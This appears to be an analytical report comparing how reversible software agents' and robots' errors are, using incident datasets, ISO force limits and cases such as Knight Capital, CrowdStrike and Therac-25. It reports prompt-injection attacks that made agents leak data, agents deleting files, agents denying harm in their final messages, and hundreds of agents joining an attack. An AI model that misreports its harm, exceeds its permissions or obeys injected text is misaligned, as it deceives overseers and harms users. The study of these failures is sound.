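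Of the 89 demonstrated attacks, 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and 44 of those disclosed data. Only two of the 72 cases in the wild involved prompt injection. Counting demonstrations and real harm together would make disclosure, the hardest effect to undo, seem far more common than the record of actual harm shows.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in every record. It calls harm "realized" if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. The registry lists this case as "demonstrated" because nobody documented harm to a customer.

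The registry has 487 records. In 336 of them, a system built on generative AI took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. This percentage depends heavily on which sources are included. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and without the ten largest sources the share would be 40%. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say that their counts can't be used to estimate risk. The registry also has a field for reversibility, but they left it out of their analysis because too few sources reported it.

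The collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some events twice. The deleted iCloud documents appear in both Zhong and colleagues' study and ROGUE-AI, and the Replit deletion appears in both ROGUE-AI and the registry.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found "no effective repair" in 42 of 695 incidents, or 6%. In one, an agent trying out a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. But the 695 include many chatbots that made false statements, and the coders applied the label only where a source supported it, so incidents whose sources didn't mention repair counted among the other 94%. Zhong and colleagues left such reports out of their percentages. Because the coding rules differ this much, neither figure shows that the other is wrong.

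### Why 40% of reports could be a tiny share of mistakes

People are much more likely to write about a mistake that destroyed a week's work than about one they reversed in ten seconds. AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026) is a rare account of nothing going wrong. The developer who wrote it let coding agents run commands for five months without asking permission, and they never deleted a file he hadn't asked them to delete. An incident collection would leave out his experience, though one developer's experience can't establish a rate.

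Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose agents make 1,081,440 mistakes with files. Only 1,440 are permanent, and one victim in 20 reports the loss. People undo the other 1,080,000 and report only one in 10,000 of them.

| | Mistakes | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1,440 | 1 in 20 | 72 |
| Undone | 1,080,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 108 |

A researcher who found all 180 reports would see that 40% of them described permanent losses, the same share Zhong and colleagues found, even though only 0.13% of the mistakes were permanent.

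The result depends on how much likelier people are to report a permanent mistake than one they undid. If that ratio is r, and q is the permanent share of reports, then the permanent share of all mistakes is

s = q / (q + r(1 − q))

With q = 40%, this gives:

| Chance of reporting a permanent mistake, compared with one that was undone (r) | Permanent share of all mistakes (s) |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 57% |
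| The same | 40% |
| 10 times as high | 6% |
| 100 times as high | 0.7% |
| 500 times as high | 0.13% |

Nobody has measured r. It is probably well above 1 for deleted files, because a loss gives people a reason to complain or ask for help. It could be below 1 for disclosures, because an owner who would soon notice a missing database may never learn that somebody has copied it, and the agent may not mention it. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents as tests, agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

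Even if we knew the true value of s, we couldn't calculate how often agents make permanent mistakes, because the total number of tasks they complete isn't public. If they completed 100 million tasks while making those 1,440 permanent mistakes, the rate was about one in 70,000 tasks, but if they completed only 10 million, it was about one in 7,000.

For the ROGUE-AI tests, the total number of sessions is known, so a rate of harm can be calculated. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline and ran five current models on them. The models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% of sessions in a matching setup without the hazard. In a smaller test of ten destructive incidents, the released versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each did harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always by deleting the iCloud documents. These figures measure how often an agent causes harm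 when a hazard is already present. Estimating the rate of permanent mistakes would also require knowing how often users' computers contain such hazards and how often users have a backup.

### What a comparison with robots would need

Testing whether software agents' errors are usually harder to undo also requires figures for robots, but no comparable dataset seems to record whether people could undo robots' errors. The Agent Incident Registry includes 44 records of physical autonomous systems that don't use generative AI, and 43 of them involved realized harm, compared with 24% of the records for software agents. This difference probably comes more from which incidents are publicized than from the robots themselves. Security researchers publish many attacks on software agents that never hurt anyone, while robots are usually included in such a collection because they have had an accident.

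A useful study would take its cases from complete activity records instead of complaints, and it would record the same things for software agents and robots:

- how many tasks they carried out, including those without errors
- every error, even if a person or the machine put it right at once
- whether anyone restored the earlier state or compensated for the effect, who helped, how long it took and what it cost
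- how severe the effect was and how many people it reached, recorded separately from whether it was permanent
- how things stood after a fixed period, such as 90 days, because early accounts of a loss are often wrong

A hospital could run such a study on an agent that orders medicines and a robot that delivers them. It would record even errors that someone fully undid, which would not appear in an incident collection. Examples would include the agent ordering the wrong drug and a pharmacist cancelling the order, or the robot dropping a box and a nurse picking it up unbroken.

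The study would have to be large, because permanent errors may be rare. If a machine completes n independent tasks without a permanent error, its true rate of permanent errors is probably below 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 tasks without a permanent error. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would take ten months to complete them.

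## How much lasting harm can one robot do?

Without such a study, the argument that robots' errors do limited harm rests mostly on physics. A robot arm can damage only what it can touch or hit with something it throws, while a software agent can email a file to anyone with an email address.

### The limits of a fixed arm

A robot arm with a reach of one metre, standing on a workshop floor, can touch only what is above a circle of about three square metres, which has room for a few people. Things it drops or throws can land a little further away. If it lets go of a part at a height of one metre while moving horizontally at 2 metres per second, the part lands about 0.9 metres away.

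A robot's motors limit how much it can lift. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to point to objects in pictures that a robot could safely handle, given limits such as 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two. The best of the major models available in September 2025 broke the limits in 38.6% of cases. Newer models may do better. If a model does choose an object that is far too heavy, such as a piano, the robot will fail to lift it, or perhaps damage itself.

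Unlike the length of its arm, a robot's top speed and the zones it must keep out of are often settings in its control program, so a software error can remove these limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition requires whoever installs a robot to protect its safety settings against unauthorised changes and to assess the threat of cyberattacks.

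A robot's reach also limits the harm less when a conveyor belt brings new objects to it. If a welding robot makes a weak joint in one car a minute and nobody notices for an eight-hour shift, 480 faulty cars leave the factory. The manufacturer can recall and repair them, but a joint could fail on the road first.

### How hard a robot can hit

A moving object's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 5 kg mass has 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second and 10 joules at 2 metres per second, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. The effect on a person depends on where the robot hits them and whether they can move away.

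ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, limits the force with which a robot working beside people may touch them. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted these limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The limits depend on the part of the body and the type of contact. When the robot clamps a body part against something else, such as a table, the limit is 160 newtons for the forearm and 140 for the chest. In an impact lasting less than half a second, the person can recoil, and the limits are at least twice as high. They are 320 newtons for the forearm and 280 for the chest.

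Zanella and colleagues explain how to estimate the force of a collision. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. The robot has mass m_R and speed v, the body part has mass m_H, and the spring has stiffness k. When the spring is at its shortest, the two masses are moving at the same speed, and the tissue has absorbed this much energy:

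½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(μk)

The masses here are "effective" masses, meaning how heavy each side feels in the collision. The specification estimates the robot's as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 6 kg of moving parts that carries 2 kg counts as 5 kg. It gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, and the chest 40 kg and 25,000. For the 5 kg robot, the formula gives these results:

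| | Forearm | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a brief impact | 320 N | 280 N |
| Estimated force at 1 m/s | 239 N | 333 N |
| Estimated force at 2 m/s | 478 N | 667 N |

At 1 metre per second, the robot stays within the limit for the forearm but not for the chest, which has much of the body's weight behind it and recoils less. At 2 metres per second, it exceeds both limits. If the forearm is resting against a table, it can't recoil, and the estimated force at 1 metre per second rises to 447 newtons. The robot would have to slow to about 0.36 metres per second to stay within the limit for clamped contact.

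These limits are meant to prevent pain, a stricter aim than preventing permanent injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the pressure at 29 places on the body at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. A robot that stays within the limits is unlikely to do irreversible harm just by bumping into somebody, and one that somewhat exceeds them may leave only a bruise.

The shape of the contact matters too, and a robot holding a kitchen knife can do serious damage with very little force. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary. It cites tests on the shoulder in which people's threshold was about 272 newtons for a cylinder but only 168 for a wedge. The standard therefore has separate limits on pressure, which IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, considers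 particularly important for sharp-edged tools and workpieces.

The standard does not cover many of the robots that people worry about. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that deal with the public. ISO (2025) also excludes work with molten metals, acids and radiating materials. The best-developed limits on force therefore apply to factory robots, whose surroundings engineers can already control.

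### Deaths and injuries at work

Industrial robots have killed people despite their small reach. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a government census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years, of which 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

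At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In an early example from July 1984, a hydraulic robot pinned a worker with 15 years' experience against a "safety pole", according to Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*. Layne adds that the worker had entered the robot's enclosure without shutting off the power.

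In such a case, the robot may have done exactly what it was programmed to do. Layne's figure therefore covers deaths that involved robots, and the number caused by robots' errors may be much smaller.

The total is also uncertain, because official injury records have no separate code for robots. Layne thinks the search probably missed some deaths. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne worked, had earlier counted at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today. The difference may come from different definitions of a robot. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), a web page updated in October 2026, still cites Layne's study, so there doesn't seem to be a newer national count.

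Newer figures do exist for injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims in one state's insurance records:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Medical care only, or no more than a week off work | 917 |
| Temporary disability | 70 |
| Permanent partial disability | 70 |
| Permanent total disability | 6 |
| Death | 1 |
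| Unknown | 12 |

About 7% of the claims involved a permanent disability or a death. The six workers who could never work again accounted for 49% of the total cost of $8.3 million.

That 7% is not the share of robots' errors that are permanent, because many of the injuries had little to do with a robot's error. In 222 claims, for example, workers had strained themselves, often by lifting or moving parts, and in 114 they had slipped, tripped or fallen. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power. The records also leave out every error that hurt nobody.

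*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined more serious accidents that US employers reported to the federal safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. It found 77 accidents that caused 93 injuries, including finger amputations and broken bones. That is about 1.2 injuries per accident, which suggests that a robot rarely hurts many people at once. In this respect, the record supports the argument from reach.

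### What follows a robot's mistake

A robot's mistakes can be divided by what people have to do afterwards:

| What happens | Example | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves an object | It puts a book on the wrong shelf | Put the book back |
| It breaks something replaceable | It drops an ordinary cup | Buy another cup |
| It destroys something unique | It spills the only sample from an operation | Little or nothing |
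| It injures or kills a person | It crushes a hand | Treat the injury, if the person survives |

People can undo most errors of the first kind and compensate for most of the second. They can restore a room well enough without returning every object to its exact position. The owner of a bookshelf, for example, only wants to find the book. Most of a household robot's errors will probably be of these two kinds, because homes contain far more ordinary objects than irreplaceable ones, but nobody seems to have measured this.

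Not all injuries are permanent. The two most common diagnoses in the Ohio claims were open wounds and bruises, most of which heal. A broken leg usually heals too, though the patient may lose months of work and be left with a limp. A severed finger is often lost permanently.

How much harm the same mistake does depends on what is nearby. A cup that a robot drops may survive on carpet but will probably break on a stone floor. If the cup is full of hot coffee and a child is underneath, the child may have scars for life. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) add in *Failing Gracefully* that a spilled drink can short-circuit electronics or make the floor slippery, so the damage may continue after the robot has stopped.

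Nguyen and colleagues want robots to plan for this. For each object or person near the robot's path, their method multiplies the probability that a failure would affect that object or person by the severity of the harm. The robot then weighs the total against the path's length. In a simulation, they compared four paths for an arm carrying an object over a table. They ran each path 60 times, with a one-in-four chance that the arm would drop the object.

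The shortest path had an average harm score of 5.6, compared with 0.27 for a path 53% longer. These scores are rough because they come from about 15 drops per path, and the method had predicted a much smaller difference. But the result makes sense, because an arm that carries a glass around a laptop can't drop it on the laptop.

A planner of this kind can make permanent damage less likely even if the robot stays just as clumsy. An agent can likewise save an old value before changing a database. But the robot has to keep its distance from things it can't replace, which is impossible in some jobs, such as helping an elderly man out of bed, where it has to hold him.

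### The objection from death

A death is irreversible by any definition of "irreversible" that researchers apply to software agents. The person who died cannot be brought back or compensated. Money can replace some of the income that the family has lost, and the insurer in Ohio recorded a cost of $154,863 for its one death claim.

The argument from reach has a serious problem, because an error that affects one person can do more lasting harm than an error that affects many. A robot that can reach only one person can still kill that person. If an agent sends the wrong opening hours to a million customers, most of them will lose nothing.

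A robot that uses little force can also do lasting harm. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give the hypothetical example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. The robot might work in a space smaller than a shoebox and never push hard enough to bruise an arm, but the patient would still have lost the organ, and a transplant, if one were available, would be a poor replacement.

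A defender of the claim can answer that robots rarely kill. If a household robot makes a million mistakes and people fix all but a few, its errors are usually easy to undo, even if one of those few is a death. That reply is fair if the question is how often errors are permanent, but a parent deciding whether to leave a robot alone with a baby will care much more about the worst error than the typical one.

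The objection also doesn't show that software agents' errors are easy to undo. Disclosing a medical record is as irreversible as causing a death, though a death is far worse. Software can also be involved in deaths, as it was when faulty programs in radiation machines killed patients. But a comparison that counted each permanent error once would give a leaked diagnosis the same weight as a death.

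### When one robot can reach further

The circle around a fixed arm is a poor model for robots that move around. A 2,000 kg car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 193,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 19,000 times as much as the 5 kg mass at 2 metres per second. It can hit several people in one accident, and no padding will reduce the force to the level where pain begins. Layne warns that automated cars, trucks and forklifts have the mass and speed to cause severe or fatal injuries, and that some have already killed people.

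Chemicals released by a robot can spread beyond anything it touches. *Implementation of a Sponge-Based Flexible Electronic Skin for Safe Human–Robot Interaction* mentions a robot accident in an Amazon warehouse that sent 24 employees to hospital. News reports at the time said that a machine had punctured a can of bear repellent. The employees were breathing the same air, though most of them were probably never within the robot's reach.

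Fire can spread even further. In July 2021 three robots collided in an Ocado grocery warehouse in south-east London and started a fire that damaged only a small part of the building, but Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders. Fires seem to be a rare cause of injury, at least among workers who claim compensation. Only two of the 1,076 claims in Ohio came from fires or explosions, and together they cost $906. But those figures don't include damage to buildings, and a household robot that leaves a pan of oil on the stove could burn down a block of flats.

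A fault that many robots share can also cause harm in many places at once, so the harm is no longer limited to what one robot can reach.

These cases help explain why Liu and colleagues gave physical agents a 3 for both reversibility and "blast radius" in their 2026 risk framework. They gave agents that call outside software services a 2 on both. A single 3 puts a system in the framework's highest risk tier, whatever its other scores.

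The score for blast radius is weaker evidence than it looks, because the framework gives a 3 to any system whose potential harm is "enterprise-wide or public-facing". A robot that works among the public can get a 3 even if it could hurt only one person at a time. A surgical robot normally operates on one patient, so its errors reach few people. Its score for reversibility is easier to defend, because a patient's death during an operation can't be undone.

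## How far does a software error spread before it is stopped?

A surgical robot operates on one patient at a time, but a software agent can write to thousands of people before anyone checks what it has sent. The lasting harm depends on how fast the agent acts, how soon people stop it and how much they can restore afterwards.

### A simple model

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

lasting effects = r × t × p

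Here r is the number of wrong actions per minute, t is the number of minutes until someone stops them, and p is the share of those actions after which nobody can restore the previous state. "Lasting" is weaker than "irreversible" because people may still compensate for some of the effects.

Suppose a clinic's agent mixes up its address list and sends 100 letters a minute to the wrong patients. This rate is illustrative but plausible. miclchen points out in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that people make such mistakes one at a time and often catch themselves partway, while an agent could make a hundred in a minute. If someone stops the clinic's agent after 30 minutes, it will have sent 3,000 letters, and the clinic can't take back any of the disclosures.

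A robot in the clinic's storeroom makes six wrong movements a minute, or 180 in the same half hour. If one in 20 breaks something, there are nine lasting effects. Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Illustrative case | Actions per minute (r) | Minutes (t) | Share nobody can restore (p) | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends private letters to the wrong patients | 100 | 30 | 100% | 3,000 |
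| The same agent, stopped sooner | 100 | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| Agent sends notes to colleagues, who recall nearly all of them unread | 100 | 30 | 1% | 30 |
| Robot puts boxes on the wrong shelves and breaks a few | 6 | 30 | 5% | 9 |
| Robot spoils blood samples | 6 | 30 | 100% | 180 |

The agent is about 17 times as fast as the robot, but how soon it is stopped and how many of its messages can be recalled matter more here. Stopping the agent after one minute divides its number of lasting effects by 30, and being able to recall 99% of its messages divides it by 100. The robot that spoils blood samples is much slower than the agent that writes to colleagues, but has six times as many lasting effects.

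The result changes again if we count the people affected. Suppose two people work within the robot's reach. Even at 100 wrong movements a minute, the robot can hurt only those two unless somebody else walks in. The agent's 3,000 letters reach 3,000 people, but this result depends on the assumption that each letter goes to a different person.

If the clinic could take back all but one of the letters and the robot injured both workers, the robot would still affect more people. The model also doesn't include how severe each harm is.

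People may also stop the robot sooner. Somebody hit by a robot notices at once, but a clinic may not learn that letters went to the wrong people until one of them calls.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012 a trading program at Knight Capital made mistakes far faster than the clinic's agent did. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It contained no AI model, but it acted without waiting for a person to approve each order.

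The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the fault developed:

1. Until 2003 Knight used a function called Power Peg. It counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. It left Power Peg on its servers but didn't test whether the function still worked.
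3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On 1 August orders with that marker reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept trading after the orders were complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

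Knight had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. No automatic limit cut off the orders, so the program kept trading while technicians looked for the cause.

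In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because incoming orders could then start Power Peg on those servers too. Rolling back a bad update is normally safe, but in this case the older version was dangerous.

### Why most of the trades stood

Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), but the SEC refused to relax its rules. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. In those six, it cancelled only trades priced at least 30% above or below the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012).

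The 30% threshold came from rules that the SEC (2010) had approved after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within a very short time. The exchanges had then cancelled trades at least 60% away from earlier prices, a figure they chose after the event. The new rules fixed the thresholds in advance:

| Number of stocks affected | How far the price must be from normal |
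|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Usually 3% to 10%, depending on the share price |
| 5 to 19 | 10% |
| 20 or more | 30% |

Knight's error was harder to undo because it affected 154 stocks, which meant the highest threshold for cancelling trades applied. An exchange might have cancelled a trade 15% away from the normal price if the error had affected only one stock, but it couldn't when 154 were affected.

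Most of the trades were probably far less than 30% away. The SEC found that Knight's trading made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, and the effect on most of the others was smaller. The rules allowed exceptions for a faulty system only if it belonged to an exchange.

The rules for cancelling trades are strict partly because a cancellation can hurt the other party. Someone who sold shares to Knight may have bought other shares to balance the sale. If an exchange cancels only the sale, that person owns more shares than they intended, perhaps while prices are falling. For this reason, several people who commented on the 2010 rules wanted exchanges to adjust the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it.

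Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, also thought Knight should bear the losses from its own mistake. She says in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was no good reason to spread them across the market.

Knight could still sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold. Its loss was about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. This cost its shareholders 70% of their equity, and other financial firms had to rescue Knight.

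### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike spread about as fast as Knight Capital's trades, but people could repair nearly all the computers it crashed.

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and regularly receives files that describe new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a file sent in July 2024 required Falcon to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of the list. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

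The mismatch had existed since February. Earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read that position, and the company's tests didn't check it either.

The faulty CrowdStrike file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. That averages about 109,000 devices for each minute the file was live.

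Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. GeekWire explains that fixing a crashed machine meant starting it in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and deleting the file. If each repair took someone 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours. The actual total may have been much lower, because Microsoft published scripts to help and worked on a faster fix for machines in its cloud.

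By 29 July, the number of Windows computers running Falcon that were online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so only a small share of them could still have been offline because of the crash.

Repairing the computers didn't undo what had happened while they were down. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off the air and left people without access to health care or banking. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found nearly 1,100 disrupted services at 759 US hospitals. More than half of these services were not clinical or couldn't be classified. The researchers measured whether the services were reachable over the internet, so their figures don't show how many patients, if any, suffered lasting harm.

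| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Time until stopped | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Spread | More than 4 million trades | About 8.5 million computers |
| Average per minute | About 89,000 | About 109,000 |
| What people restored | Some trades in six stocks | Nearly all the computers within ten days |
| What they couldn't restore | Most of the trades | Missed flights, delayed care and lost working time |

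How widely an error spreads therefore doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Both errors had millions of direct effects, but people reversed most of those effects only in CrowdStrike's case.

The CrowdStrike case also shows a weakness in the model, which leaves out any harm that occurs after the faulty program stops acting. Hospitals and airlines were still losing services long after 05:27 because their computers stayed down until someone repaired them. An estimate of the total harm would have to include each computer's repair time as well as the 78 minutes.

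CrowdStrike now sends such files to a small group of computers first and checks for problems before sending the files to more. If it had sent the July file to only 1% of the computers that crashed and noticed the fault there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Knight and CrowdStrike both stopped their faults within an hour and a half. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined how often anyone manages to stop an AI system that is doing harm. Two AI models independently classified 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, and Perez excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. The remaining 1,213 divide as follows:

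| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, and built-in technical stops halted it in under 3%. In 340 of the 972 incidents where nothing stopped the system, a stop was available but nobody used it, much as nobody at Knight acted on the 97 emails.

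Perez doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, so the 80% doesn't mean that 972 systems went on doing damage indefinitely. One case without a stop is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer. In another, a security robot bumped into a child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but by then the harm was complete.

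This rule seems hard to apply consistently, because Perez does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian.

More autonomous systems were more likely to have a stop. Of the tools that only produce an output, 18% had one, compared with 23% of systems that assist a person's decision and 32% of those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Once Perez controlled for autonomy, the type of harm made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.10).

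Perez's most autonomous group includes self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software agents, and 81 of its 120 incidents involved physical harm. We therefore can't conclude from this group that software agents are easier to stop than robots.

The type of harm makes more difference to why a stop was missing. Perez looked at 632 cases in which a stop was possible in principle but didn't exist. In 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm, what was missing was technology, such as a sensor that could recognise the hazard in time. Technology was missing in only 11 of the 139 cases of economic harm, and the rest lacked a law or institution that could require a stop.

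This suggests that t is often short for a robot because the accident is over in seconds, and often long for a harmful digital system because nobody has the duty or authority to switch it off. But Perez's categories can't establish this for software agents, because only six of the 30 most autonomous systems without a technical stop were software agents.

The two AI models agreed about what stopped the system in only about 80% of cases, and their labels for autonomy were less reliable. Like other incident collections, the database also probably misses most errors that were stopped early, so technical stops may work much more often than the 32 cases suggest.

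### Robots that share a fault

Thousands of robots can share one fault. In June 2026 the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars, nearly its whole US fleet. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that the cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times. The US road-safety regulator said every recalled car had the same fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

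Five months later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

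A fleet changes the result of the clinic example. If 1,500 storeroom robots receive the same faulty update, and each has two people within reach, the fault can hurt 3,000 people, as many as received the agent's letters. Together, the robots make 9,000 wrong movements a minute, 90 times the agent's rate.

Robots with the same fault may fail at different times, however. Each Waymo car had to reach a closed road before its fault mattered, which helps explain why Waymo knew of only 13 entries into construction zones by its fleet of thousands when it announced the June recall. CrowdStrike's file could crash a computer during ordinary operation. A robot fleet could also fail all at once if an update removed every robot's speed limit.

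A fault that rarely causes a failure does less harm per minute, but people may take much longer to find it. Flight-control software contributed to two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. US regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, so airlines kept flying the same design for more than four months after the first. A 737 MAX isn't a robot in the ordinary sense, because it has pilots on board, but the software could move part of the tail without their command.

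A company can also use a shared update to repair a whole fleet. Perez notes that when Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 over their automatic steering, it sent them new software and every car stayed on the road. This is easier than restarting millions of crashed computers by hand, but it can only prevent further accidents, not undo injuries the cars have already caused.

Since every robot runs on software, both sides of the argument can claim a fleet-wide failure caused by a bad update.

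Software agents also run as many copies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, describes an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Comparing all the copies of an agent with a single robot exaggerates the difference in how far errors spread. A fair comparison would be between one copy and one robot, or between all the copies and all the robots that share the same software.

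## How did software faults in the Therac-25 kill patients?

A fault can kill people even when it affects only a few machines. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Only 11 were installed, but between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three died from the effects.

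Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and US and Canadian government records. According to Leveson in *Medical Devices*, there was no official accident investigation, so some details of how AECL wrote and tested the software are still missing.

### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 sped up electrons to treat tumours. It aimed the electrons directly at tumours near the skin. For deeper tumours, it fired them at a target that turned them into X-rays.

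In electron mode, the current was low, and magnets swept the narrow beam to spread it over the treatment area. X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much current because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed many of them.

A turntable moved scanning magnets into the beam's path for electron treatment, or a target and filter for X-ray treatment. In a third position, it held a mirror that let the operator use ordinary light to check where the beam would land. The beam was supposed to stay off in that position. The high current was safe only with the target and filter in place, because without them the patient would receive a concentrated beam of electrons.

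Older machines guarded against this with hardware interlocks. An interlock stops a machine from running unless some condition holds, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven off while its door is open. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. One programmer had developed that software over several years, partly from code for an older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no reason for the figure.

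### Six overdoses

Doctors measure absorbed radiation in grays. One gray is 100 rads, the unit used in the 1980s. A typical single treatment delivers about 2 grays. A dose of 5 grays to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, but the Therac-25's overdoses hit much smaller areas.

| Accident | Estimated dose (grays) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | 150 to 200, possibly twice | She lost a breast and the use of one arm, and was in constant pain |
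| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | 130 to 170 | She died of her cancer in November; otherwise she would have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably much less than in 1987 | She needed surgery and skin grafts, and had a minor disability and scars |
| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | 165 to 250 | He lost the use of both legs and an arm, and died of complications five months later |
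| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | About 250, from a later test | He died of the overdose three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, 17 January 1987 | 80 to 100 | He died of complications in April, though he already had terminal cancer |

These doses are rough. When several clinics reproduced the Tyler fault, the dose varied enormously from one machine to another.

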